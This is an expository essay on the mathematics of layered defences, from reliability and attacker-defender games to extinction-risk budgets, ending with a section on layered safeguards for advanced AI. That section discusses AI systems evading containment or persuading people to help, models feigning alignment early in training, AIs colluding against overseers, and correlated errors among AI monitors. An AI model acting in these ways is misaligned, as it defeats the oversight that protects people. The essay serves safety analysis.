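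The formula for s gives about 99%. An attacker fails 285 times on average before breaking all 15 layers, and Lohn calculates the chance of going unnoticed that many times as 0.95^285, or about one in 2.2 million. But some attackers are lucky and fail far fewer times, so the defender has far fewer chances to catch them. With these cases included, an attacker's chance of success is about one in 22,000, so four or five out of 100,000 attackers would be expected to get through.

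Lohn's general conclusion still holds, because 22 layers would bring the risk below 5%. But the correction changes which improvements help most. Under Lohn's approximation, doubling any one of the number of layers, the detection rate or the number of tries each layer withstands would cut the risk to about one in 100 million. Under the exact formula, doubling the number of layers cuts it to 0.02%, while doubling either of the others leaves it at about 1%.

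Both calculations assume that attackers don't share what they learn. Lohn expects them to be reluctant to share, since defenders could listen in and repair the broken layers. If they did share, one attacker's success against a layer would help all the others. A repair made after catching one attacker might also shut out others, which would help the defender, but the model leaves this out.

### When both sides decide what to spend

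In all these calculations Q is fixed, but an attacker can often raise it by spending more. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, analyses a game in which a layer holds with probability

t^m / (t^m + T^m),

where t is what the defender spends on it and T is what the attacker spends. The exponent m measures how strongly the outcome favours the bigger spender. If m is 1, a defender who spends twice as much as the attacker holds the layer two thirds of the time.

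Hausken compares a layered system, where the attacker must beat every part, with a chain, where beating any one part is enough. In a chain, the attacker can concentrate on whichever part is easiest to attack, while the defender has to protect them all. Layers generally favour the defender, who can then concentrate on whichever part is easiest to defend. Hausken assumes that the parts are independent.

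If m is 1 and both sides value the system equally and pay the same for each unit of effort, they spend equal amounts in Hausken's solution, so each layer falls half the time. With two layers, an attack succeeds 25% of the time and the attacker spends 25% of the system's value, so the expected gain is zero. With three or more layers the attacker would lose money, so Hausken concludes that the attacker gives up and the system becomes completely secure for almost no expense.

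Kovenock and Roberson (2012) point out in a comment on Hausken's article that this can't be a stable outcome. If the defender spends almost nothing, the attacker can return and cheaply outspend the defender at every layer. They also criticise later papers, including Levitin and Hausken's study of spares and protection, for assuming that each side should always spread its spending evenly. Hausken (2012) replied that their conditions were equivalent to ones already in his article. His article did require that neither side expect a loss, but this doesn't answer the objection to what he said would happen when that requirement isn't met.

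Kovenock and Roberson describe a solution that Clark and Konrad found in 2007 for the case where m is 1. In that solution, if there are ten layers and both sides value the system equally, the attacker stays away eight times out of nine. When it does attack, it spends nine times as much as the defender at every layer, which gives it a 90% chance of winning each layer and a 35% chance of getting through all ten. Overall, the attacker succeeds on 3.9% of occasions, in large part because it is usually deterred from attacking.

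In the same solution, the attacker succeeds 15% of the time against three layers and 0.37% against a hundred. Once there are more than a few layers, doubling their number roughly halves the risk. In Sandberg's formula, doubling the number of layers squares P, which would take it from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion.

Colonel Blotto games, a different family of models, give a similar result. In these games, two sides divide limited budgets among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. Paarporn and Marden (2026) explain in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* that each side generally has to randomise, because an opponent who can predict a fixed division can exploit it.

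Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026), in *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, restate the solution for a version in which each side has to keep to its budget only on average. In their setting the defender must win every contest, but swapping the roles gives the layered case. If the attacker has budget A and the defender has budget D, an attack on N layers succeeds with probability

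A / (2ND),

provided that ND is at least A. With equal budgets, the attacker succeeds half the time against one layer and 5% of the time against ten.

The defender achieves this by concentrating on one layer, chosen at random, while the attacker has to prepare for all of them. People seem to find this strategy naturally. Kovenock and Roberson report an experiment with four targets in which more than 80% of the players who needed only one win concentrated on a single target. The strategy works only while the choice stays secret, since an attacker who knew which layer was defended could ignore the others.

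Rearranging the formula gives the budget needed to hold the probability of failure to P. A single defence requires A/(2P), which is Sandberg's cost function, derived here from a model of conflict. N layers require A/(2NP), so ten layers are only ten times cheaper than an equally reliable single defence, not a hundred million times. Holding an attacker to one success in 10 billion with ten layers would take 500 million times the attacker's budget.

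This result applies to attackers who can turn money into strength at every layer as easily as the defender can. Q^N is a better guide when the attacker's abilities are fixed, the attacker gets only one try, and the layers fail independently.

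## Combining strong and weak defences under one budget

Sandberg gave every layer the same cost function, 1/Q, but making border checks more reliable doesn't cost the same as making vaccine stockpiles more reliable. Suppose instead that layer i costs a_i/Q_i, where a_i depends on the type of layer. At equal reliability, a layer with an a of 100 costs a hundred times as much as one with an a of 1. If failures are independent, the cheapest design still spends the same amount on every layer, however much the values of a differ.

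### Equal spending, unequal strength

To prove this, multiply together the sums that the defender spends on the N layers:

(a₁/Q₁) × (a₂/Q₂) × … × (a_N/Q_N) = (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_N)/P.

The target P fixes the right-hand side, so the product is the same however the defender divides the money. Positive numbers with a given product have the smallest total when they are all equal, so each layer should receive (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_N/P)^(1/N). If every a is 1, the total is N × P^(-1/N), the earlier cost of N equal layers.

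An example shows this without the formula. Halving a layer's failure rate Q doubles its price, so the defender has to spend as much again on that layer. Suppose the defender has spent 500 on one layer and 2,000 on another. Halving the first layer's failure rate costs another 500, and letting the second's double saves 1,000. P stays the same, the defender saves 500 overall, and both layers now cost 1,000.

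Suppose a cheap kind of layer has an a of 1, an expensive kind has an a of 100, and the target is one failure in 10,000.

| Design | Cheap layer fails | Expensive layer fails | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spending | 0.1% | 10% | 2,000 |
| Equal quality | 1% | 1% | 10,100 |
| Cheap layer alone | 0.01% | – | 10,000 |
| Expensive layer alone | – | 0.01% | 1,000,000 |

When one of two layers is more expensive than the other, making both equally good costs more than leaving the expensive one out. The expensive layer is worth including only as a weak layer behind a strong, cheap one.

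The defender can divide a budget this way without knowing either a, and a moderately uneven split does little harm. Splitting the 2,000 two to one raises P only from 1 in 10,000 to 1.125 in 10,000, though a nine-to-one split nearly triples it. The values of a matter when deciding whether to build the expensive layer. Reaching a given P costs 2 × √(100/P) with both layers and 1/P with the cheap layer alone, so the pair is cheaper only if the required P is below 1 in 400.

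Equal spending is best only if the layers' cost functions also have the same shape. If one layer's price rises as 1/Q² while the others' prices rise as 1/Q, it should get half as much as each of the others, because a given percentage increase in spending improves that layer only half as much.

The second layer could also be a cheap one. Two independent cheap layers that each fail 1% of the time would cost only 200. But if they share 10% of their failures, then to be as reliable together, each can fail only about once in 1,000 times. The pair then costs about 2,000, the same as the cheap and expensive layers together. The expensive layer is therefore worth buying only if it would share no failures with the first layer and a second cheap one would share more than about a tenth.

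### Prevention, response and resilience

Eighteen years after the mailing-list post, Sandberg returned to the question of how to divide a budget among different kinds of defence in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020). The paper groups humanity's defences into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to recover from it. A pandemic engineered by terrorists could get past prevention because somebody wants it to happen, past response because it spreads by itself, and past resilience because people carry it wherever they go.

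Shelters count as part of a layer here because the threat is extinction, which a shelter might prevent even after everything else has failed. They did not answer Atkins's question, which was about stopping a nuclear bomb.

The probability that a given threat causes extinction is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

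This formula applies the rule P(A and B) = P(A|B) × P(B) twice, so it holds whether or not the layers fail independently. Q^N needs independence because it uses each layer's failure rate against all threats. In the earlier example of easy and hard threats, the second layer fails against 10% of all threats but 83% of those that get past the first layer, so 83% is the correct rate to use.

The dependence is still present, since it raises that rate to 83%. To use the formula, someone has to estimate e for global catastrophes that prevention and response have failed to stop, and there are hardly any such cases to learn from.

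Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which of the three probabilities a given sum could halve the most times. Halving any of them halves p, however large or small that probability is. Suppose c is 50%, g is 20% and e is 1%, so that p is one in 1,000. Cutting c by ten percentage points lowers p by a fifth, but cutting g by ten points or e by only half a point halves p. A planner who compared percentage points would therefore undervalue work on e.

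A probability close to 100% may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage is global almost at once, so g is close to 1 and spending on response would do little. Money is better spent on finding and deflecting asteroids (prevention) or on securing food supplies for the years after an impact (resilience).

The paper recommends paying for all three layers when each has a decent chance of stopping a threat, because each layer becomes harder to improve as the cheap measures run out. It does not specify a cost function. Under Sandberg's 2002 cost function, a large budget should be split equally among the three layers, even when the parameter a differs between them.

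A small budget may be best spent entirely on one layer, because it can run out before the best layer becomes as hard to improve as the others. With the cheap and expensive layers above, any budget below 400 should go to the cheap one. This threshold falls to 99 if a useless layer costs nothing, so that the price is a × (1/Q − 1). The defender should then spend the first 99 units on the cheap layer and split the rest equally between the two. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that defence in depth tends to be best only when the total budget is relatively large.

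### When one layer changes another

The halving rule assumes that work on one layer does not change the other two probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set aside interactions between layers and between risks, but give examples of both good and bad ones. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment that would make the disease survivable, and so weaken resilience. The same restrictions might incidentally hinder terrorists. If a measure halves g but raises e by half, p falls by only a quarter.

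Prevention can also fail to reduce p if it stops only threats that later layers would have stopped anyway. Suppose that half of all catastrophes are easy to contain and never become global, while the other half always do. A programme that prevents only the easy half cuts c by 50%, but g rises from 50% to 100%, so p doesn't change. The defender therefore needs to know which catastrophes a measure would prevent, as well as how many.

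Some events weaken all three layers without threatening extinction themselves. A regional war can damage the international cooperation that prevention and response both need. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and because of the congestion, aircraft were taxiing on the runway, which was usually kept clear of them. Measures against such risk factors don't fit neatly into a budget for any one layer, and the paper leaves open whether they are a better use of money than measures against particular threats.

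### Should earlier layers get more?

The essay *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* objects that prevention deserves more money than response, and response more than resilience, because threats reach the earlier layers more often. It accepts that halving any of the three probabilities reduces the risk of extinction equally, but doubts that extinction is the only outcome to measure.

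Prevention is used most often because it faces every threat, but that alone is no reason to favour it. Most of its successes are against threats that response or resilience would have kept from causing extinction, and in the product c × g × e these two effects cancel exactly. Frequent use favours prevention only if smaller disasters count too, as they do in this example, where each layer stops 90% of what reaches it.

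| Change | Catastrophe | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Halve c | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Halve g | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Halve e | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |

All three changes reduce the risk of extinction equally, but halving c also prevents more lesser disasters than the other two do. Cotton-Barratt replied that the paper had considered only extinction, and agreed that society should lean towards response and especially prevention because they also serve other values.

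The essay argues that the order of priority holds even for someone who cares mainly about the distant future. It assumes that the value of saving a life is inversely proportional to the surviving population, and that saving a life costs the same in any disaster. It also assumes that the probability of a disaster follows a power law, so that each tenfold increase in severity makes disasters rarer by the same factor.

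The essay fits this curve to forecasts for 2023 to 2100, which give a 9% risk that more than a tenth of humanity dies and a 1% risk of extinction. On that curve, disasters that leave a thousandth as many survivors deserve about 35% as much weight, because their rarity more than offsets the greater value of each life.

Cotton-Barratt replied that this part of the argument depends heavily on the power law. The largest events sometimes have a different cause from the smaller ones, such as a new technology, and are then more likely than the power law predicts. The essay's author answered that deaths in the largest wars fall off faster than a power law. There are no data on disasters that kill most of humanity, so neither could settle the matter. The case for favouring prevention is much stronger when it rests on the lesser disasters in the table, because it then doesn't depend on a power law.

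### A complicated defence and a simple one

Layers can differ in complexity as well as price. A complicated defence can handle many situations but almost certainly contains mistakes, while a simple one handles fewer but may contain none. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of heart pacemakers in which a basic hardware circuit backs up elaborate software. The primary shutdown system at Sizewell B needs a lot of code because its software also tests the system's hardware and manages its spare parts.

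One of the two researchers had worked on assessing Sizewell B in the early 1990s. The limit that Littlewood and Rushby put on the chance of both systems failing is p_A × p_B, where p_A is the probability that the complicated system, A, fails when a threat comes, and p_B is the probability that the simple one, B, contains a flaw. The pair can't fail unless A fails and B is flawed, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is flawed) = P(A fails | B is flawed) × p_B.

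A flaw in B's design doesn't change the probability that A will mishandle this particular threat, so P(A fails | B is flawed) is p_A.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains this step with two urns. One urn holds a ball for every threat the reactor could face, and the ball is black if A would mishandle that threat. The other holds a ball for every version of B that the same kind of team could have built, and the ball is black if that version is flawed. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

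This step isn't valid for two ordinary layers. As the difficulty model showed, a threat that has got past A is probably a hard one, so B is more likely to fail against it too. Littlewood and Rushby avoid measuring that dependence by assuming the worst case, in which a flawed B fails whenever A does.

The drawback is a pessimistic answer. In the earlier example, p_A was one in 1,000 and p_B was 1%, which gave a limit of one in 100,000. If a flawed B missed only 1% of the threats that beat A, the true figure would be one in 10 million.

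"Perfect" has a narrow meaning here. B has to be free of dangerous failures, but it needn't meet every detail of its specification.

The method doesn't justify using Q^10 for Sandberg's ten layers, because Q^10 requires nine multiplications and the method supports only one. With one complicated layer and two simple ones, the bound is p_A times the probability that both simple ones are flawed. Those two flaws may have the same origin, such as a textbook error or a shared design method, so we can't simply multiply their probabilities.

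### What doubt about the numbers does

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor who doubts one may have reason to doubt the other. This shared uncertainty means the assessor can't simply multiply the two average probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the designers misunderstood how the reactor behaves. If they did, p_A is 0.91% and p_B is 9.1%. If they didn't, p_A is 0.01% and p_B is 0.1%. The averages are one in 1,000 and 1%, and multiplying them gives one in 100,000. But the average of the product is 8.3 in 100,000, because both probabilities are high in the same case.

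In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) looked for upper limits that hold however the two doubts are related. One method is to add one standard deviation to each average before multiplying them. In the example, this gives about 14 in 100,000, which is above the true figure of 8.3.

An assessor who can give only levels of confidence can guarantee much less. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 100,000 and 95% confident that p_B is below 1%. The probability of joint failure could still be as high as about 5%, because there could be a 5% chance that both bounds are wrong together, and p_A and p_B could then both be 1.

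The limit improves greatly if the assessor can rule out the worst values. With certainty that p_A is at most one in 1,000 and p_B at most 10%, Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula gives about 5 in a million. (They print 10 in a million, through a slip in the arithmetic.)

They also give a limit of 2 in a million for an assessor who has the same 95% confidence and is certain only that the average of p_A is at most one in 100,000 and the average of p_B at most 1%. That limit is too low, because those beliefs allow a 9-in-a-million chance that A always fails and B is certainly flawed, which alone makes joint failure more likely than 2 in a million. The lowest limit these beliefs support is about one in 100,000, the same as the limit on the average of p_A, so the simple backup adds almost nothing to the guarantee.

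A confidence bound on the product of p_A and p_B is easier to support than an estimate of its average. Someone who is 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that p_B is too, can be at least 85% confident that their product is below one in 100 million. The two bounds are multiplied, and the remaining doubt is at most the sum of the separate doubts, 5% and 10%. This doesn't limit how large the product could be in the other 15% of cases, so it can't replace an average when a disaster would do great harm.

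Littlewood and Rushby put all the shared doubt into a separate number, C, the probability of a fault that defeats both systems. The limit on joint failure becomes

C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, based on British limits on such claims. With p_A at one in 1,000 and p_B at 1%, the total is about 2 in 100,000. In the 2010 version, Littlewood and Rushby assumed a p_B of one in 1,000, which makes the simple system ten times more trustworthy but lowers the total only to 1.1 in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues cite a claim of one in a billion for the combined safety systems of a newer British reactor design. To support a claim that strong, C would also have to be below one in a billion.

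An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 had a fault of the kind that C covers. Both computers that moved fuel between its tanks were defective, and the one the system judged healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed completely. Two engines stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew landed safely at Amsterdam. The mistake was in the rules for judging which computer was healthy, so building either computer more carefully to those rules would not have helped.

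### Evidence that a simple layer is flawless

A long run without failure is weaker evidence of perfection than it seems, because a system that fails once in a billion times would probably produce the same record. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace "perfect" with "quasi-perfect", meaning that the system fails with a probability of at most ε, a number small enough to ignore. The limit on joint failure becomes

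ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B,

where p_B is now the probability that the simple system is not quasi-perfect.

If a reactor needs its protection system twice a year for 50 years, an ε of one in 10,000 gives 99% confidence that the system never fails in its lifetime. But that value is too large for the joint claim, because it adds almost one in 10,000 to a limit that would otherwise be one in 100,000.

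Testing increases confidence in quasi-perfection, but slowly. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, where ε is one in a million, the upper limit on p_B starts at about 10%. It falls to 4.7% after 1,000 tests without a failure and to 2.5% after 100,000, and becomes negligible only after 10 million.

The simple layer must also avoid acting when it shouldn't. In May 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls. Its monitoring equipment treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and reset the system that carried the data. The pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as its designers intended, so checking its construction for flaws would not have found the problem.

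### Dividing the money between the two systems

If Sandberg's price applied to p_A, p_B and C, each with its own a, the equal-spending rule would still hold for the complicated and simple systems. Spending on reducing C should be C/(p_A × p_B) times the amount spent on each system, ignoring the factor of 1 − C, which is close to 1. When C equals p_A × p_B, as in Littlewood and Rushby's figures, the cheapest design spends a third of the budget on each system and a third on what they share, such as their sensors and the safety requirements behind both designs.

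## Layered safeguards for advanced AI

In 2002 Sandberg treated a superintelligence as a possible single defence. Writers now more often treat AI as the threat, and the layers are safeguards meant to stop an AI system, or a person using one, from causing a disaster.

Many safeguards on AI are themselves AI systems, built in much the same way as the system they guard, so they may share its flaws and fail together. The 2002 debate hardly considered this kind of shared failure, since vaccines and border checks have little in common with the threats they stop.

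### The case for layers

Engineers add safety margins and spare supports to a bridge so that it stands when a part fails, rather than trying to make it indestructible. Advocates of layering want to make AI safe in the same way. They judge a safeguard by how much it lowers the risk for its cost, how far its failures overlap with those of other safeguards, and whether it covers their weaknesses. They don't reject it just because somebody can describe a case in which it fails.

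One way to sort the safeguards is into alignment, constraint and containment. Alignment gives the system goals that don't lead it to harm people. Constraint limits what the system can do, for example by restricting its computing power. Containment uses isolated computers, monitoring and automatic shutdown to keep a system that would do harm from acting.

According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told a United Nations meeting in September 2026 that serious risks arise when a system has a misaligned goal, enough capability to pursue it and surroundings that let it act. If all three conditions are necessary, removing any one prevents these risks, so alignment, constraint and containment count as three layers of defence.

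Containment measures do not fail independently, because a more capable system is more likely to get past each of them. Bengio called it almost certain that, if capabilities keep growing and alignment remains unsolved, some AIs will be "smart enough to go through our defenses", perhaps by persuading a person to help. Suppose five measures each fail 10% of the time against one system and 90% of the time against its successor. If the failures are independent for each system, the first gets past all five once in 100,000 attempts, and the successor does so 59% of the time.

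Advocates of layered safeguards respond that the system doesn't know which safeguards surround it and can hardly find out without setting off an alarm. However, an undetected system could still overcome the layers one at a time. Advocates also respond that limiting the system's capabilities makes it weaker against every other layer at once, a shared cause that helps the defender. The second response seems stronger, because developers publish much of their safety research and later systems can learn about safeguards from it.

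Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that, because individual safeguards have limits, defence in depth "may be needed" to prevent certain harmful outcomes. Their example combines a model trained to behave safely with input filters, output filters and monitors. Developers had already begun to adopt this approach by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Bengio and colleagues add a layer outside the technology, which they call societal resilience and which includes screening DNA orders and stockpiling vaccines in case the technical safeguards fail.

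They list 17 technical safeguards, but N should be lower than 17 because the safeguards don't all protect against the same threat. Suppose a user wants instructions for making a weapon. Removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its answers could each stop that user. Confining an AI agent to an isolated computer wouldn't, because the user needs only text. A watermark identifying text as AI-generated could help investigators afterwards, but it wouldn't stop the user from getting the instructions.

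Q is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues call the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses a key challenge for policymakers. They also find little concrete evidence that most of the resilience measures work against AI risks.

### The case for one argument that people can check

Someone deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence might prefer one strong safety argument, simple enough to check step by step, over many weaker ones. Each extra safeguard can interact with the others, which makes the whole system harder to understand. Researchers who find the central problem daunting may also build many small layers instead of trying to solve it.

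If any one sound argument would establish that a system is safe, the chance that all the arguments are flawed can be calculated like the chance that every layer of defence fails, even though arguments don't stop threats themselves. If five rough arguments each have an independent 30% chance of being flawed, there is a 0.24% chance that all five are flawed, which is better than one strong argument with a 1% chance of a flaw. But if the five also have more than about a 0.8% chance of resting on the same mistake, the single argument is more trustworthy. A shared mistake seems much more likely than that for a kind of machine that nobody has built before.

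Strong arguments are hard to find, and any argument may contain a flaw that its checkers missed. A developer with a strong argument would still have reason to add layers, as long as they didn't undermine it. Without such an argument, the developer has to rely on the layers and needs to know whether they fail for the same reasons.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) consider that question for techniques that developers use to shape a system during design or training. They begin with the same ten-layer example as Sandberg and add that if the ten techniques always fail together, they protect no better than one alone.

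Dung and Mai compare seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of those ratings with ones from an AI that follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one will do better than its supervisor.
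- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and rewards the winner.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats.
- Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
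- Scientist AI, a proposal from Bengio and others, would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

Dung and Mai then ask how each technique would fare under seven conditions. Developers may be unwilling to accept a "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that safety requires. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. Several AIs may collude against the people overseeing them. Training on a narrow task may make a model misbehave more widely, as happened when researchers trained models to write insecure code, which Dung and Mai call emergent misalignment. Judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. Finally, a model may behave well in training but generalise from it dangerously.

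In the table, "yes" means that the condition gives the technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

| Technique | Unpaid safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge answers | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
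| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Dung and Mai based these verdicts on how each technique works and on published research, without measuring failure rates. RLHF, for example, works poorly for very capable systems because people can't reliably rate work far beyond their own skill, but collusion between AIs can't corrupt ratings that come directly from people. RLAIF might keep working as systems improve, but nobody has shown that it works when the AI giving feedback is much weaker than the one in training. A sudden jump in capabilities could create that gap, and it could also leave a weak-to-strong supervisor too far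 behind the system it supervises.

Debate might work for more capable AI, but Dung and Mai expect it to have a limit too, just as gorillas could not judge a debate between humans. They count Debate as safe from deception because of mathematical results in which honest debaters win under idealised assumptions. They count representation engineering as safe from emergent misalignment because researchers have traced that behaviour to identifiable patterns inside models. However, a model that became deceptive before anyone applied the technique might still evade it.

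Scientist AI has no goals, so it would not deceive people if deception requires goals. But a system without goals would probably be less capable, which gives companies a reason to build something else. Iterated amplification is expensive because a person has to divide up every task.

Dung and Mai's written reasons conflict with their table in three places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and that extreme capability is a failure condition for Scientist AI. Counting deception and collusion gives iterated amplification four failure conditions instead of two, which weakens their claim that it is one of the two techniques with the fewest. Even in the table, representation engineering has no more failure conditions than iterated amplification.

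RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation overlap the most, since the same six conditions threaten both. Five of those six also threaten RLHF, so adding either technique to RLHF doesn't remove any condition from RLHF's list. Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair with no condition in common, even if every "unclear" counts as a "yes".

### What follows for research

Dung and Mai conclude that relying on RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation carries high risk. They would often fund research on a technique that fails differently from the others, even if it fails more often. This fits the earlier example about difficulty, where replacing one layer in ten with a different kind made the defence about 90 times safer.

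They see Scientist AI and iterated amplification as promising but too expensive for companies in a race, and suggest that publicly funded projects develop them. They prefer Scientist AI because it needs no human annotations and has no obvious limit on performance. They also want political action to make developers more willing to pay for safety. The most widely shared weakness is dangerous generalisation, which threatens every technique except Scientist AI, so they rank it among the most urgent research topics.

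The paper's other main proposal is to combine Debate with representation engineering, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition listed as a cause of failure for both. The combination looks less secure if models are both deceptive and prone to collude, because deception can defeat representation engineering while collusion defeats Debate. These two conditions could easily coincide, since a model that pretends to be aligned may well be the kind that would collude.

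The safety tax also differs from the other conditions because a technique whose tax is too high is never built and can't back up another. If Debate's tax is too high, the pair is just representation engineering, which has two failure conditions. The techniques also have to work together. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering all fit the way companies now train models, but Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process.

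A "yes" in the table doesn't show how often a technique would fail. Suppose early deception occurs in one system in ten. If the deception always defeats three techniques, all three fail together in at least 10% of systems. If each technique instead has an independent 30% chance of failing when deception occurs, deception defeats all three in only 0.27% of systems. The table would be the same in both cases. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and say neither list is exhaustive. They leave out monitoring, testing and governance, which they consider promising as further layers because these work so differently from the techniques they analyse.

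### Errors that language models share

Researchers can measure shared failure directly for ordinary mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 language models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

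Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and designs differed, so a developer who picks the two best models available may get two with unusually similar mistakes. Models may also be linked in ways the developer can't see. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

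This matters when one model checks another's work, because a checker that makes the same mistake won't catch it. It doesn't show how often both are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports this for a panel of nine models that judged 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. The nine judges provided as much information as 2.18 independent ones. By the same formula, a panel with that correlation would never be worth more than 2.6 independent judges, however many were added.

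An obvious remedy is to choose models from different families, meaning series of models with a common origin. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 models from five families on five sets of true and false claims. They measured how often both models in a pair accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, that probability is

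p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the value if errors were independent, and the second is the amount that shared errors add. Gorbett and colleagues used two simple statistical methods to estimate each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one method, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

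If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the formula gives a 9.8% chance that both accept a false claim. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that chance to 8.2%. Cutting each model's error rate to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. For a pair of AI checkers like these, a developer may gain more from improving both than from finding two that differ. The experiment used factual claims, so its results don't show whether the same holds for deception or collusion.

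Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both models pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they have made the same error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.
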